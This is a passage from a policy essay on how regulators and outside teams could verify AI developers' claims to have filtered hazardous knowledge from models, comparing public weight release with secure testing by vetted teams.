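A company that sells access to its model has a strong commercial reason to keep the weights private, whether or not its claim to have removed hazardous knowledge is true. Its refusal to publish them is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false. Customers are also unlikely to punish the refusal. The people at risk from a false claim are mostly not customers, and most customers want a capable model and have no reason to care whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

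The EU's rules reflect the view that public weights and legal access complement each other. Arab48 reports that some open-source models are exempt from part of the duty to document, but models with systemic risk are not. Publishing a model can therefore replace some documentation only when the risks are modest. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office can't assess compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how companies trained them.

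Tests on public weights could also help the AI Office decide where to look. The office has only 40 people working on safety and needs this kind of help. Suppose a university team recovers weapons knowledge from an open model whose developer says it filtered its training data. The scientific panel could treat this as grounds for an alert, and the AI Office could then evaluate the developer's closed models.

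The weakness of a shared system is that each side may leave the work to the other. For example, it seems that no outsider has yet run a recovery test on the filter behind gpt-oss. A regulator that relies on outsiders has to check that they are running the tests, and pay for the tests if they are not.

Other people see the release of weights as the danger itself. UK AISI has warned of the irreversible risk of misuse from open models, and Virkkunen said, according to cash.ch, that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Neither goes as far as to say that release should never serve as a means of verification, but the argument for that view can be reconstructed. Let $q$ be the probability that a removal claim is false, and $H$ the harm that would follow if people could recover the knowledge from public weights. Testing in public has some value $V_{\text{public}}$,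 and a confidential test by a few experts has a smaller value, $V_{\text{secure}}$. Publishing the weights in order to test the claim makes sense only if

$$V_{\text{public}}-V_{\text{secure}}>q\,H$$

The claims that most need testing are doubtful ones about serious hazards, for which both $q$ and $H$ are large. Release is therefore the worst way to test them, which gives a developer a persuasive reason against publishing weights so that others can verify its filter.

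The argument is much less persuasive when the developer is going to publish anyway, because the release causes the harm whether or not anyone tests the model, and testing can only help. $H$ may also be small, as GovAI judged it to be for Evo 2, because better models were already public. If the developer is abroad and would never admit testers, no secure test is available and $V_{\text{secure}}$ is zero. These exceptions cover most of the open-weight models that outsiders have tested so far, so the argument gives no reason to stop testing them. It is a strong reason against a law that would require companies to publish weights as proof of a removal claim.

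### Testing without a full release

A developer could instead give the weights to several vetted teams, who would work in a secure facility or on the developer's own machines. If the teams also had the unfiltered twin and the removed documents, they could run better tests than anyone who had only downloaded the model. Under the Illinois law, sharing a model mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer could admit testers before it had to publish its safety report. In the EU, the Commission could appoint the teams itself and set the terms of access.

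Using more than one team matters a great deal. In the earlier example, one failed recovery with a test that finds hidden knowledge half the time lowered the probability that the knowledge remained from 80% to 67%. Suppose that three teams try independently and all fail. Hidden knowledge would escape all three only 12.5% of the time, so the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.8\cdot 0.125}{0.8\cdot 0.125+0.2}\approx 33\%$$

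Real teams would do worse than this because they would try many of the same attacks. Whoever picks the teams should therefore look for people who use different methods, not just the three best-known groups.

The terms of access could still undermine the testing. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review. For secure testing to replace some of the scrutiny that public weights allow, somebody other than the developer would have to choose the teams, and the teams would need the right to publish the model's score and the recovery cost without the developer's approval, though they could keep the method secret. Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target, which is a good reason to do the work on the developer's premises if the developer can't watch the work.

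A developer could also publish a small model trained with the same filter, along with an otherwise identical model trained without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The small unfiltered model would add little danger, since comparable models trained on unfiltered text are already public, and the developer would keep its large model private.

This would suit a filter for biology papers better than one for hacking skills. Outsiders would still not know whether the developer had used the same filter on its large model, but the AI Office could find out by requesting the filter's code, settings and document counts for both models under Article 91 and comparing them. The comparison would require no biologists or graphics processors, and the developer would risk a fine if it lied.
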